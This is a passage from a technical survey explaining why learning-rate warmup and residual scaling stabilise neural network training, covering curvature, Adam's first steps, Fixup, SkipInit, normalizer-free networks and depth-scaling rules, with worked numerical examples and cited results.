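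Goyal and colleagues pointed out that this reasoning fails at the start of training, when the network changes rapidly. They first trained at the low rate for five passes over the data and then jumped to the high rate, but the jump could make the training error spike. Raising the rate by an equal amount at every step over the same five passes solved the problem, and the large-batch network matched the small-batch network's accuracy. The exact length of the ramp made little difference. Within three months, *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) and *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) both listed warmup among the state-of-the-art techniques for large batches.

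Also in June 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They increased the learning rate linearly for the first 4,000 steps, then decreased it in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. They gave the formula but didn't explain why they used warmup. Later language models adopted much of the design, including warmup.

### Curvature and the largest safe step

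Take a loss with one weight, L(x) = λx²/2, where λ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient is λx, so a training step gives

x(new) = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the weight x by 1 − ηλ. The weight moves towards the minimum at 0 only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ. With η = 0.02 and λ = 200, the factor is −3, and a weight that starts at 1 goes to −3, then 9, then −27. With the same η and λ = 50, the factor is 0 and the weight reaches the minimum in one step.

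A real network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate. Suppose the sharpness is 200 at the start of training and soon falls to 50. The rate then has to start below 0.01 but can later rise to almost 0.04. A fixed rate would have to be below 0.01 for the whole run.

*A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2021) looked for this pattern by measuring sharpness during training on many classification tasks. In successful runs, the weights either avoided regions of high curvature or moved out of them early, into flatter regions where a higher learning rate was safe. Warmup improved stability as much as batch normalization, layer normalization or several careful ways of choosing the starting weights. This may explain why only some networks need warmup,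 since it helps less where engineers have already dealt with the curvature in another way.

In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), Kalra and Barkeshli systematically tested warmup with plain gradient steps and with Adam, and concluded that nearly all of its benefit comes from allowing a larger peak rate. They also found that, depending on the starting weights, sharpness may rise at first instead of falling. Warmup can help in both cases, because a rising learning rate pushes the weights towards flatter regions as well as giving them time to get there. A step slightly too large for the current sharpness briefly raises the loss and moves the weights into a flatter region.

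According to *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), a language model's sharpness is extremely low before training, jumps after the first update, and then declines. An engineer who set the learning rate from the sharpness measured before the first step would therefore choose one that is far too high.

### Adam's first steps

Most language models train with Adam or a close relative, so the limit of 2/λ does not apply to them directly. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients g and another, v, of their squares:

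m(t) = β₁m(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g(t)

v(t) = β₂v(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g(t)²

Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. It then changes the weight by −η·m̂/√v̂, where m̂ and v̂ are the corrected averages. This formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

At the first step m = 0.1g, and dividing by 0.1 gives m̂ = g. Likewise v = 0.001g², and dividing by 0.001 gives v̂ = g². The weight therefore moves by

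−η · g/√(g²) = −η or +η

depending only on the sign of the gradient. A weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves exactly as far as one with a gradient of 1,000. This is easy to get wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the correction multiplies v by 1,000 and concludes that the first step is much smaller than intended, but v is itself only a thousandth of g², and the two factors cancel.

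In *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (2019), Liyuan Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue that Adam needs warmup because its early estimates of v are unreliable. After a few steps, v̂ averages only a few squared gradients, so the factor 1/√v̂ can vary widely. To test this, they took a translation model that ordinary Adam trained badly without warmup, and for the first 2,000 steps they froze the weights and updated only v. The model trained properly once they unfroze the weights. They then designed RAdam (rectified Adam), which shrinks the early steps by a factor calculated from the estimated variance of 1/√v̂.

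That factor depends only on the step number and β₂, not on the gradients, so RAdam has a fixed warmup schedule built in. With β₂ = 0.999, the factor multiplies the learning rate by about 0.02 at the fifth step and 0.65 at the thousandth. Ma and Yarats argued in *On the Adequacy of Untuned Warmup for Adaptive Optimization* (2019) that the variance analysis was mistaken and that the size of the update is what matters. At the first step, for example, v̂ is least reliable because it rests on a single gradient, but m̂ varies with it, so the step always has size η.

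The trouble may be that η is a large step for Adam. If a weight's gradient is g at the first step and −g at the second, the two nearly cancel in m, and the second step is only about 0.05η. Steps come close to η when successive gradients are similar. The frozen start does not settle the dispute, because filling v in advance probably changed the size of the first steps as well as their variance.

Ma and Yarats recommended a linear warmup over 2/(1 − β₂) steps, or 2,000 steps at β₂ = 0.999. In their tests it did about as well as RAdam. Their rule is simpler than RAdam and requires no new optimizer, but it cannot fully explain warmup length because it does not depend on the peak learning rate or the length of the run.

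### Layer placement and update size

The original Transformer applies layer normalization after each residual addition (post-norm). In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong and colleagues showed mathematically that the expected gradients near the output of a post-norm network are large at the start of training, so a high learning rate makes training unstable. If the normalization is inside the residual branch instead (pre-norm), the gradients are well behaved. This explains why post-norm Transformers need warmup more than pre-norm ones. The explanation fits plain gradient descent better than Adam, though, because a large gradient does not make Adam's first step larger.

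In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024), Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi asked more broadly in what sense the early updates are too large. In small GPT-style language models, they measured the length of each update, how far it turned the weights, and how much it changed the network's internal representations. They found that warmup counteracts large turns early in training, which matter because normalization often removes the effect of the weights' length, leaving only their direction to affect the output. They also found that large batches help less at the start of training than later on, so a learning rate suited to a large batch is too high at first. Goyal and colleagues had run into the same problem when their scaling rule failed early in training.

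### The curvature theories of 2025

Standard optimization theory assumes one upper limit on curvature that holds everywhere. Under that assumption the start of training is no different from the rest, and nothing calls for a smaller rate there. An older refinement lets the limit grow with the length of the gradient. But as Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, point out, gradients sometimes grow early in training, and the refined theory would then prescribe smaller and smaller steps. They made the limit depend on the loss instead:

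‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(f(w) − f*)

The left side is the sharpness at weights w, f(w) is the loss there, f* is the lowest possible loss, and H₀ and H₁ are constants. In *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same condition, except that f(w) − f* is raised to a power ρ.

A safe learning rate follows from the condition. Alimisis and colleagues use

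η = 1 / (10H₀ + 20H₁(f(w) − f*))

If H₀ = 2 and H₁ = 20, the learning rate η is 1/4,020, or about 0.00025, when the loss is 10 above its minimum. It is 0.0024 when the loss is 1 above the minimum and 0.017 when the loss is 0.1 above, and it never exceeds 0.05. The falling loss raises the learning rate, so nobody has to choose a number of warmup steps.

The main theorems compare this schedule with a fixed rate. Let Δ be the loss above its minimum at the start and ε the accuracy wanted at the end. For convex losses, which have a single valley and no false minima, Alimisis and colleagues prove that a fixed rate can need a number of steps that grows roughly as H₁Δ²/ε, ignoring a logarithm. With the rising rate, the number of steps is at most

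40H₀D²/ε + 40H₁D²

where D is the starting distance from the minimum. Only the first term contains ε. Asking for ten times the accuracy multiplies the fixed-rate figure by about ten, while the H₁ term for the rising rate stays the same. The fixed rate has to be small enough for the steep region at the start, and it remains that small long after the weights have left.

This leaves open whether a schedule that starts at some rate and then lowers it could do as well. Liu and colleagues show that it cannot in general. For ρ = 1 and losses that need not be convex, they prove a lower bound on the number of steps that applies to every schedule in which the rate never rises. They also show that, in some cases, warmup speeds up gradient descent by a factor proportional to the number of steps, or to its square root when the gradients are noisy.

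The guarantees weaken as the assumptions come closer to real training. According to Alimisis and colleagues, both teams' worst-case results for general non-convex losses improve by only a constant factor with warmup. Proofs of a larger advantage assume either that the gradient always points sufficiently towards a nearby minimum, or that the gradient cannot be small while the loss is still high. The theorem by Alimisis and colleagues for training in batches also assumes that one set of weights minimizes the loss on every example at once. This is plausible for a network large enough to memorize its data, but much less so for a language model that sees most of its text once. Liu and colleagues allow noisier gradients but say their analysis does not cover momentum or Adam. The theorems of Alimisis and colleagues don't cover Adam either.

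Alimisis and colleagues prove that the curvature condition holds for some simple cases, including deep networks that have no nonlinear functions and whose layers have balanced weights, two-layer networks with a penalty on large weights, and a simplified Transformer with one attention layer. They also trained language models of 70 to 410 million weights at very low learning rates and estimated the curvature during training. For much of early training, the curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss. When they trained the smallest model at higher learning rates, the curvature later began to rise, always at about the same loss. The falling phase accounted for about a fifth of the total reduction in loss. The condition describes this phase well but doesn't explain the later rise.

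For practical use, Alimisis and colleagues simplified their schedule to one setting, C. While the loss exceeds C, they divide the planned rate by loss/C. With C = 4 and a loss of 10, training runs at 40% of the peak rate, and it reaches the full rate once the loss falls to 4. In language models and a small image Transformer, the schedule matched a tuned linear warmup, and both did better than no warmup. These models trained with Adam or a variant of it, which the theorems do not cover, and the researchers chose C by trying three values. The result shows that the loss can be used to decide when to raise the rate, but it does not test the proofs.

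Liu and colleagues tested their schedule by training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with six runs per method. Accuracy was 85.9% with their schedule, 85.8% with linear warmup and 85.6% without warmup, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Differences this small are only weak evidence of which schedule is better. Both kinds of warmup gave a large gain on their synthetic example, a steep valley with a gently sloping floor, but they had built that example to satisfy the theory.

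### A rate that rises and then falls

Both of these theories produce a learning rate that rises and levels off, but in practice engineers usually lower it again later. In *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?*, Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues (2026) derived both the rise and the later decrease from one formula. They studied optimizers such as Muon and Lion, in which the learning rate sets the size of every step, whatever the size of the gradient. In Adam, this is true only of the first step.

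Write Δ for the current loss above its minimum. In their theorem the learning rate is

η = Δ / (D(K₀ + K₁Δ + K_ρΔ^ρ))

where D bounds the distance to the minimum and the expression in the inner brackets is the limit on curvature. Setting D, K₀ and K_ρ to 1, K₁ to 0 and ρ to 2 gives η = Δ/(1 + Δ²). The rate is 0.1 at Δ = 10, rises to 0.5 at Δ = 1, and is back to 0.1 at Δ = 0.1. Far from the minimum the high curvature keeps the steps short. Close to it the gradient shrinks but the step does not shrink with it, so the rate has to fall or the weights will keep overshooting.

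The theorem requires star-convexity, which means the loss behaves like a convex function along every straight line to the best weights. Riabinin and colleagues checked their curvature limit on real runs and found that a quadratic fitted better than a straight line over all of training. They suggest that earlier straight-line fits looked adequate because those fits covered only the beginning of training.

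Their scheduler sets the end of warmup automatically. On language models of 124 and 210 million weights and on an image Transformer, it matched or beat the best warmup length found by hand. It needs only a rough estimate of the final loss. In one test, any value from 3 to 4 worked, while 0 or 5 did noticeably worse. The scheduler still relies on parts of the conventional recipe. It sets its constants so that the curve resembles a standard schedule near the peak, and after warmup it switches to an ordinary decay, partly because the theoretical rate becomes too small. The tests therefore support the derived warmup much more than the derived decay.

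### How long warmup should last

Topollai and Choromanska found that the best warmup length often depends on how long training continues afterwards, which it would not if warmup only got training through a dangerous start. They trained Llama-style language models of 60, 100 and 350 million weights with many combinations of peak learning rate and warmup length. Little or no warmup was enough at low peak rates, but at high ones the best warmup length grew with the length of the run. In the best runs of 128,000 steps, warmup took up between 23% and 39% of the steps, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 1–5% as typical.

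The shortest warmup that prevented failure was often far shorter than the one that gave the lowest loss. In one comparison of two successful runs, the run with the longer warmup overtook the other only after both had finished warming up, which stability alone cannot explain.

This explanation uses the same arithmetic as the example with λ, applied to two directions at once. Suppose the peak rate is 0.02, and the curvature is 5 in a gentle direction and 99 in a steep one. Each step at the peak rate multiplies the error in the gentle direction by 0.9 and the error in the steep direction by −0.98. Both errors shrink, but the steep one shrinks very slowly because each step moves the weight almost as far from the minimum on the other side of the valley. At half the peak rate, the factors are 0.95 and 0.01. Steps taken during warmup therefore reduce the error in the gentle direction more slowly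 but remove the error in the steep direction almost immediately.

In a long run, the direction that converges most slowly determines the final loss. In this model, warmup should take up a share of the run if the peak learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sum of the two curvatures, which is 0.0192 here. Below that threshold, a long run does best with no warmup. Curvature is constant in the model, so warmup can help even without the falling curvature that the 2025 theories depend on. Both effects may contribute in real networks, as Topollai and Choromanska acknowledge.

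*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* reports a similar link between peak learning rate and warmup but attributes it to the time sharpness takes to decline. In its experiments, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak rate as the rate increased eightfold, then stayed the same when the rate doubled again.

In practice, the two-direction account helps predict a good warmup length. Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula for the loss to three short runs at each peak rate, ending the fit at 50,000 or 75,000 steps. They then used the formula to choose warmup lengths for runs of up to a million steps. At a peak rate of 0.005, they got a warmup of about 400,000 steps, which led to a final loss of 3.303, compared with 3.314 for a 10% warmup and 3.322 for a 1,000-step warmup.

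### Which explanations let people drop warmup

If an explanation has identified the cause, engineers should be able to address that cause another way and then shorten or drop warmup. Architectural explanations have led to this most directly. Xiong and colleagues moved the normalization inside the residual branches, removed warmup, and got results comparable to the usual recipe in less training time. *Weighted Residuals for Very Deep Networks* (2016) describes networks of up to 1,192 layers whose residual branches started at zero and which trained at a learning rate of 0.1 without warmup. But Topollai and Choromanska still found large gains from warmup at high peak rates in Llama-style models, which already have their normalization inside the branches. Moving the normalization therefore removes one reason for warmup but not all of them.

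The variance account has done less to remove the need for warmup. RAdam users don't have to set a warmup length, but only because RAdam warms up internally. Kalra and Barkeshli proposed starting Adam's v from the square of the first gradient instead of from zero. If Adam's usual correction stays in place and the gradients keep about the same size, this multiplies the step by √(1 − β₂ᵗ), which is 0.03 at the first step and 0.8 at the thousandth, so it is also a warmup schedule. Their other proposal, which relies more on the curvature account, is to start at the highest learning rate the network can tolerate. This saves warmup steps and in some cases makes warmup unnecessary.

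Kosson and colleagues greatly reduced the need for warmup in their small GPT models, and sometimes eliminated it, by changing the optimizer to directly limit how far each update turns the weights or changes the representations. Limiting only the length of the update is not enough, which is probably why Alimisis and colleagues describe this approach as a partial remedy. Nobody has shown that it works as well in the largest models.

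Shortening warmup can also cause problems that do not show up in a single training run. Companies often tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wider one, following a theory called μP, whose derivation does not mention warmup. In tests reported in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), a warmup of 1–5% of the run made this method unreliable, because the losses at different widths became too noisy to compare. A warmup of 10% made the losses much smoother, and the researchers used 20% to be safe.

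Lowering the peak learning rate is the simplest way to avoid a long warmup, and it may raise the loss only slightly. In Topollai and Choromanska's million-step runs, a peak rate of 0.0005 with 1,000 steps of warmup reached a loss of 3.311. The best loss at ten times that rate was only 0.008 lower and required at least 390,000 steps of warmup.

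## Residual scaling: a constant found by trial and later derived

Warmup deals with an unstable start by changing the learning rate. Residual scaling changes the network instead. It multiplies the output of each residual branch by a constant s, usually below one, before adding it to the input:

y = x + sF(x)

Engineers first chose the residual scaling constant s by trial and error. Theorists later worked out how it should depend on the number of blocks, and then had to revise their answer for Transformers.

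### Networks that died

The trick comes from Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues (2016), who added residual connections to Google's Inception image networks in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*. The number of filters, the small grids of weights that a layer slides over an image, sets a network's width. Networks with more than 1,000 filters "died" during training. After a few tens of thousands of steps, the last layer before the final averaging began to output only zeros.

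Neither lowering the learning rate nor adding an extra batch normalization to the layer that failed prevented this. Szegedy and colleagues also considered the warmup that He and colleagues had used for very deep residual networks. With very many filters, even a warmup rate of 0.00001 was too high, and the later high-rate phase could undo the warmup's effect. Multiplying the residual branches by a factor between 0.1 and 0.3 stabilized training and never seemed to harm the final accuracy, even in networks that did not need it.

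Szegedy and colleagues described scaling in four short paragraphs. They gave no reason why it worked or why the factor should lie in that range, and they published no comparison of different factors.

A year later, Lim, Son and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution*, reused the factor 0.1 for a different task, reconstructing a sharp image from a low-resolution one. They had removed batch normalization from their network, and training became numerically unstable when they made the layers wide. Scaling fixed the instability in their largest single-scale model, which had 32 blocks and 256 filters per layer. Another of their models, with 80 blocks but only 64 filters per layer, trained without scaling. *A Systematic Survey of Deep Learning-based Single-Image Super-Resolution* (2021) has a separate entry for residual scaling among the field's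 design techniques.

### How the signal grows

The usual derivation follows the variance of the activations through an untrained network. For any block,

Var(x + sF) = Var(x) + s²Var(F) + 2s·Cov(x, F)

The last term measures how much the branch's output tends to vary with its input. Before training, each block's weights are random numbers with mean zero, drawn independently of the other blocks' weights. A branch is then as likely to push an activation up as down, so the covariance is zero, which is called the independence assumption.

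Common starting weights also give the branch output about the same variance as its input. Each block then multiplies the variance by 1 + s², and L blocks multiply it by (1 + s²)ᴸ. If batch normalization holds every branch output at a variance of 1 instead, each block adds 1. Starting from a variance of 1, a network of 50 blocks ends up as follows:

| Residual branches | Variance after 50 blocks |
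|---|---|
| Unscaled (s = 1) | 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ |
| s = 0.3 | 74 |
| Normalized to a variance of 1 | 51 |
| s = 1/√50, or about 0.14 | 2.7 |
| s = 0.1 | 1.6 |

With s = 1/√L, the growth is (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which stays below 2.72 for any number of blocks. The factors 0.1 and 0.3 equal 1/√L at 100 and about 11 blocks, so the hand-set range was sensible for networks of roughly 11 to 100 blocks.

The derivation reproduces the remedy much better than it explains the original failure. Szegedy and colleagues' networks failed when they were made wider, but width does not appear in the formula. Their branches already contained batch normalization, which should have prevented exponential growth. The networks also failed long after the first training step, which is the only step the calculation describes. The 80-block network of Lim and colleagues does not fit the derivation well either. Without scaling,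 its variance should have grown by a factor of 2⁸⁰, so its branch outputs presumably started out much smaller than the derivation assumes.

### Batch normalization as residual scaling

The table's row for normalized branches suggests why batch normalization helps very deep residual networks. De and Smith (2020) worked out the explanation in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*. The input to the fiftieth block has a variance of about 50. Batch normalization divides this input by √50 before the branch uses it, so the branch output has a variance of about 1 and supplies only 1/51 of the variance leaving the block. An unnormalized branch would supply half. At initialization, most blocks deep in a normalized network therefore pass their input along almost unchanged. Engineers who added batch normalization for other reasons were also getting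 residual scaling.

De and Smith measured the variances in untrained networks and found the growth they had predicted. They then tested the explanation by removing normalization and keeping only the scaling. Their method, SkipInit, places one learned multiplier at the end of each residual branch. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tuned the learning rate separately for each one. In this table of test accuracies, d is the number of residual blocks:

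| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| SkipInit, multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| SkipInit, multiplier starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| SkipInit, multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

The last row shows that preventing explosion is not enough, and that the branches also have to be small compared with what bypasses them. Dividing x + F(x) by √2 keeps the variance at 1 throughout the network, so activations don't explode in the forward pass. But it also halves the original input's share of the variance at every block, so that share is only 2⁻⁵⁰ after 50 blocks. Batch-normalized networks whose branches were not relatively small, such as those with normalization on the bypass, also failed at large depths.

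This evidence is stronger than any for the covariate-shift account of batch normalization, because De and Smith varied the proposed cause and left normalization out. But the explanation covers only part of what batch normalization does. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network reached 74.9% accuracy with SkipInit and 75.0% with batch normalization when trained on batches of 256 images. With batches of 4,096, SkipInit reached only 70.8%, while batch normalization stayed at 74.9%.

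De and Smith attributed the large-batch gap to the higher learning rates that batch normalization allows. They found that such rates help only when batches are large. With small batches, networks with and without normalization trained best at similar learning rates, far below the highest each could tolerate. They concluded that higher learning rates are not the main benefit of batch normalization in residual networks, contrary to Bjorck and colleagues. The two sets of results conflict less than this suggests, because the 110-layer network that Bjorck and colleagues trained without normalization had no residual scaling either. Its growing activations could explain why it needed such a tiny learning rate. With SkipInit, even the 1,000-layer network trained best at a learning rate of about 0.5.

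### Updates that add up

The variance argument describes a network before training. *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) had already examined the first training steps. The random outputs of different branches partly cancel, but the paper proved that their updates move the network's output in highly correlated directions, because every branch changes to reduce the same loss. If one step should change the output by an amount of order η, the learning rate, each of the L branches should contribute only about η/L.

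A branch with two layers of one weight each shows what this requires:

F(x) = a₂a₁x

The gradient for a₁ is proportional to a₂x. A training step changes a₁ by about η·a₂x, which changes F by about η(a₂x)². For this to equal η/L, a₂x must be 1/√L. The same argument applies to a₂. With x = 1 and 50 blocks, each weight should start at about 0.14 instead of 1. The branch output then starts at 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.02, which is a factor of 1/L, much smaller than the 1/√L that the variance argument gives.

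For branches of m layers, the general rule multiplies the starting weights by L^(−1/(2m−2)). The resulting method, Fixup, also sets the last layer of each branch to zero so that every block starts by returning its input. It then adds a few learned multipliers and offsets.

Zhang and colleagues tested networks of up to 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10. After one pass over the data, Fixup matched batch normalization at the same learning rate, while dividing each block by √2 stopped working at that rate beyond 100 layers. One pass is a poor guide to final accuracy. On ImageNet, a 50-layer Fixup network fitted the training data better than the normalized network but did worse on new images, with a test error of 27.6%. Stronger regularization lowered its error to 24.0%, compared with 23.3% for batch normalization with the same kind of regularization. In a Transformer for translating English into German,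 Fixup and layer normalization both scored 29.3 on the standard BLEU scale.

The two teams disagree about whether Fixup needs its rescaled starting weights. Zhang and colleagues call them essential, but De and Smith found that either the rescaling or the zeroed last layer was sufficient in the residual networks they used, since both make the branches small. In De and Smith's large-batch ImageNet test, Fixup scored 73.0% and lost less accuracy than SkipInit, so its extra parts seem to help there.

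### Building without normalization

Researchers at DeepMind then tried to calculate the scale of every block in advance. Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, used blocks of the form

x(new) = x + αf(x/β)

where f is designed to preserve variance, α is a constant and β is the predicted standard deviation of x. Since the branch input always has a variance of 1, each block adds α² to the variance. With α = 0.2, 50 blocks in a row would raise it from 1 to 3. The theory supplies every β but not α, which they picked after trying a few values.

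This network had good signal propagation according to the variance calculation. But when Brock, De and Smith plotted the activations of an untrained 600-layer version, they found that each channel had a large average value shared by all inputs, which grew with depth until it exceeded the variation between inputs. The cause was the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output is never negative, and for normally distributed inputs it averages about 0.4. If 1,000 random weights happen to average 0.001 instead of zero, they add 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.4 to the next value for every input. When the researchers removed this function, the shared average disappeared. The variance calculation did not reveal the problem because it describes one example across many random networks, while training requires one network to tell many examples apart.

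They removed the shift by subtracting the average from each set of weights throughout training. With extra regularization, a 288-layer network then matched batch normalization on ImageNet at 79.5% accuracy. Without the regularization, two of five runs collapsed. With only four images per batch, a 50-layer version reached 69.9% in a short training run, compared with 55.7% for a batch-normalized network. But in EfficientNet-B0, a leading small network that an automated search had helped to design, the method lowered accuracy by 3.2 points even after extensive tuning.

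Large batches remained a problem until *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) added a limit on the gradients. For each unit in a layer, the method shrinks the gradient if the ratio of its length to the length of the weights exceeds a set maximum. With a maximum of 0.01 and weights of length 2, a gradient of length 1 shrinks to 0.02. The largest network reached 86.5% on ImageNet, the best result at the time without extra data, and a smaller one matched EfficientNet-B7 while training up to 8.7 times faster.

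They had started from a list of four benefits of batch normalization: smaller outputs from the residual branches, no shift in the average activations, regularization, and stable training with large batches. Their network uses a separate replacement to provide each benefit. Because the network works, there is good evidence that the list covers most of what batch normalization did for image classifiers. Residual scaling accounts for only one of the four benefits.

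### Carrying a learning rate to greater depth

Residual scaling also affects whether engineers can tune a learning rate on a shallow network and reuse it in a deeper one. μP lets them reuse learning rates across widths, but Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023) found in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* that the best learning rate under μP still shifted as they added layers. Scaling the residual branches by 1/√L largely removed the shift, while adding normalization without the scaling helped less. They tested this in convolutional networks and image Transformers, on datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

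Their explanation is that, with this scaling, networks of different depths approximate the same infinitely deep network. If networks with 20 and 200 blocks are coarse and fine versions of one process, their training curves should look alike and the same settings should suit both. Without the scaling, the networks don't approach a limit as depth increases. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) confirmed this in networks without nonlinear functions. At a fixed learning rate, the activity diverged with depth when the branch multiplier stayed constant, and approached a limit when the multiplier was proportional to 1/√L.

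Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, analyzed initialization and weight updates together. They considered every rule that multiplies branches by L^(−α) and makes the weight updates proportional to L^(−γ). To keep the untrained network's output from exploding with depth, α must be at least 1/2. During training, each update contributes L^(−α−γ) to the output, and L such contributions point in nearly the same direction, so they add up to L^(1−α−γ). If α + γ is below 1, this change in the output explodes with depth, and if it is above 1, a deep enough network learns almost nothing.

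That leaves the rules with α + γ = 1. Among these, Yang and colleagues argued for α = γ = 1/2, because larger values of α make neighbouring layers compute nearly the same thing. Under their rule, going from 10 blocks to 1,000 makes both the branch multiplier and Adam's learning rate ten times smaller. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate stays the same because the smaller multiplier already shrinks the gradients.

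Their proof covers only branches with a single layer. They said that no rule of this form would work properly for branches with two or more layers, such as those in Transformers. In their tests on a Transformer language model, the best settings did shift with depth.

### The dispute over 1/√L and 1/L

When a branch has two layers, training changes both weight matrices. Part of the change in the branch's output comes from each matrix separately, and part comes from the two changes multiplied together. With 100 blocks and α = 1/2, the multiplier and the typical update size are both 0.1. A change in one matrix contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per block, or 1 over the whole network. The joint change contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per block, or 0.1 in total. With 10,000 blocks, that total falls to 0.01. As depth increases, the joint contribution shrinks toward zero, and the branch learns less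 than its design allows.

With α = 1, the multiplier for 100 blocks is 0.01 and the updates keep their full size. The separate and joint changes then both add up to about 1 at any depth. This rule, called CompleteP, comes from *Don't be lazy* (2025), which compared it with 1/√L scaling and with μP without depth scaling. In language models of 179 layers, CompleteP had a loss of 2.330, μP 2.386 and 1/√L scaling 2.417. To reach the same loss as μP, CompleteP needed 34.4% less computation and 1/√L scaling needed 23.7% more. 1/√L scaling, the earlier derived rule, therefore did worse than no depth scaling on the kind of network that its derivation had excluded.

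Later results mostly favour 1/L for Transformers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found it effective with every optimizer tested, in models of 3 to 192 layers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derived the choice from the number of layers in a branch. In its tests on GPT-2-style models, the best learning rate stayed the same with 1/L but drifted with 1/√L. Bordelon and colleagues had seen good transfer with 1/√L in image Transformers, but their training runs were short, so a slow drift might not have shown.

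*On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) arrives at 1/L differently, by proving that this factor is enough to keep the steepness and curvature of the loss within bounds that don't depend on depth. The proof assumes nothing about random starting weights or how layers correlate, so it avoids the weakest part of the variance argument. But it doesn't show that 1/L is necessary, so a larger factor might also work.

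The dispute is not quite over. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the square root in its theory. The choice is less clear for a Transformer that applies the same block many times. *Loop-μP* (2026) derives the scaling for this case separately, because repeated outputs of one set of weights are not independent draws. The most awkward result for depth scaling is in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), where the best learning rate stayed at about 0.25 under three kinds of residual scaling and three kinds of starting weights. That work used its own optimizer, so the need for depth scaling may depend partly on how the optimizer sets its step size.

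### Repairing hyper-connections

Researchers have since used the same understanding to repair a newer design. Hyper-connections replace the single bypass of a residual network with several parallel streams, and let the network learn how to mix them at every layer. This improves results, but according to *mHC* (2025), from DeepSeek, it also makes training severely unstable, because the input no longer passes through the network unchanged.

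The bypass now multiplies the streams by a learned matrix at each layer, so 60 layers apply 60 matrices in a row. If each matrix lengthened the signal by 10%, the signal would grow about 300-fold. Shrinking the residual branches would not prevent this, because the growth happens on the bypass.

DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, forces each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1. With two streams, one such matrix gives each stream 90% of its own value and 10% of the other's. Values of 10 and 2 become 9.2 and 2.8, which still add up to 12. As *KromHC* (2026) explains, such a matrix can never increase a signal's magnitude, and multiplying any number of them gives another doubly stochastic matrix. The guarantee therefore holds at every depth, and nobody has to choose a scaling constant for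 the bypass.

The guarantee is narrower than both papers' phrase "restoring the identity mapping" might suggest. In the example with two streams, the sum stays the same through every layer, but the difference between the streams shrinks by a fifth each time and would almost vanish after 60 layers of the same mixing. Training can produce matrices that mix less. In practice the matrices are also only approximately doubly stochastic, as *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out, because the program computes them by rescaling rows and columns in turn and has to stop after a finite number of rounds.

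DeepSeek adopted the design in its V4 series of language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the weights a layer uses to read from and write to the streams are also bounded and non-negative, so that signals do not cancel. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most tools for studying trained networks assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to this design.

### Depths that nobody had tried

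An engineer in 2016 who wanted to train a network of 1,000 blocks could have copied the factor 0.1 from Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper contained no warning against doing so. By the variance formula, the variance would then grow to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, while a factor of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, would hold it at 2.7. By the same formula, a factor of 0.1 is harmless up to about 100 blocks.

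De and Smith could therefore predict which of their 1,000-layer networks should train, and Zhang and colleagues could set the starting weights of a 10,000-layer network without trying other values. Researchers who derive a constant also know which assumptions it depends on, which they can't learn just from seeing that it works. Yang and colleagues knew that their rule did not cover branches with several layers, and the Transformers that later did badly with 1/√L had branches of this kind.

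The derivations predict how a setting should change with depth, but they don't give its value at the depth where tuning starts. Yang and colleagues leave a constant in front of 1/√L for engineers to tune on a small network. In one experiment, Bordelon and colleagues used 3/√L because it made the network learn more at realistic depths.

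## Tricks without an explanation and tricks that failed retesting

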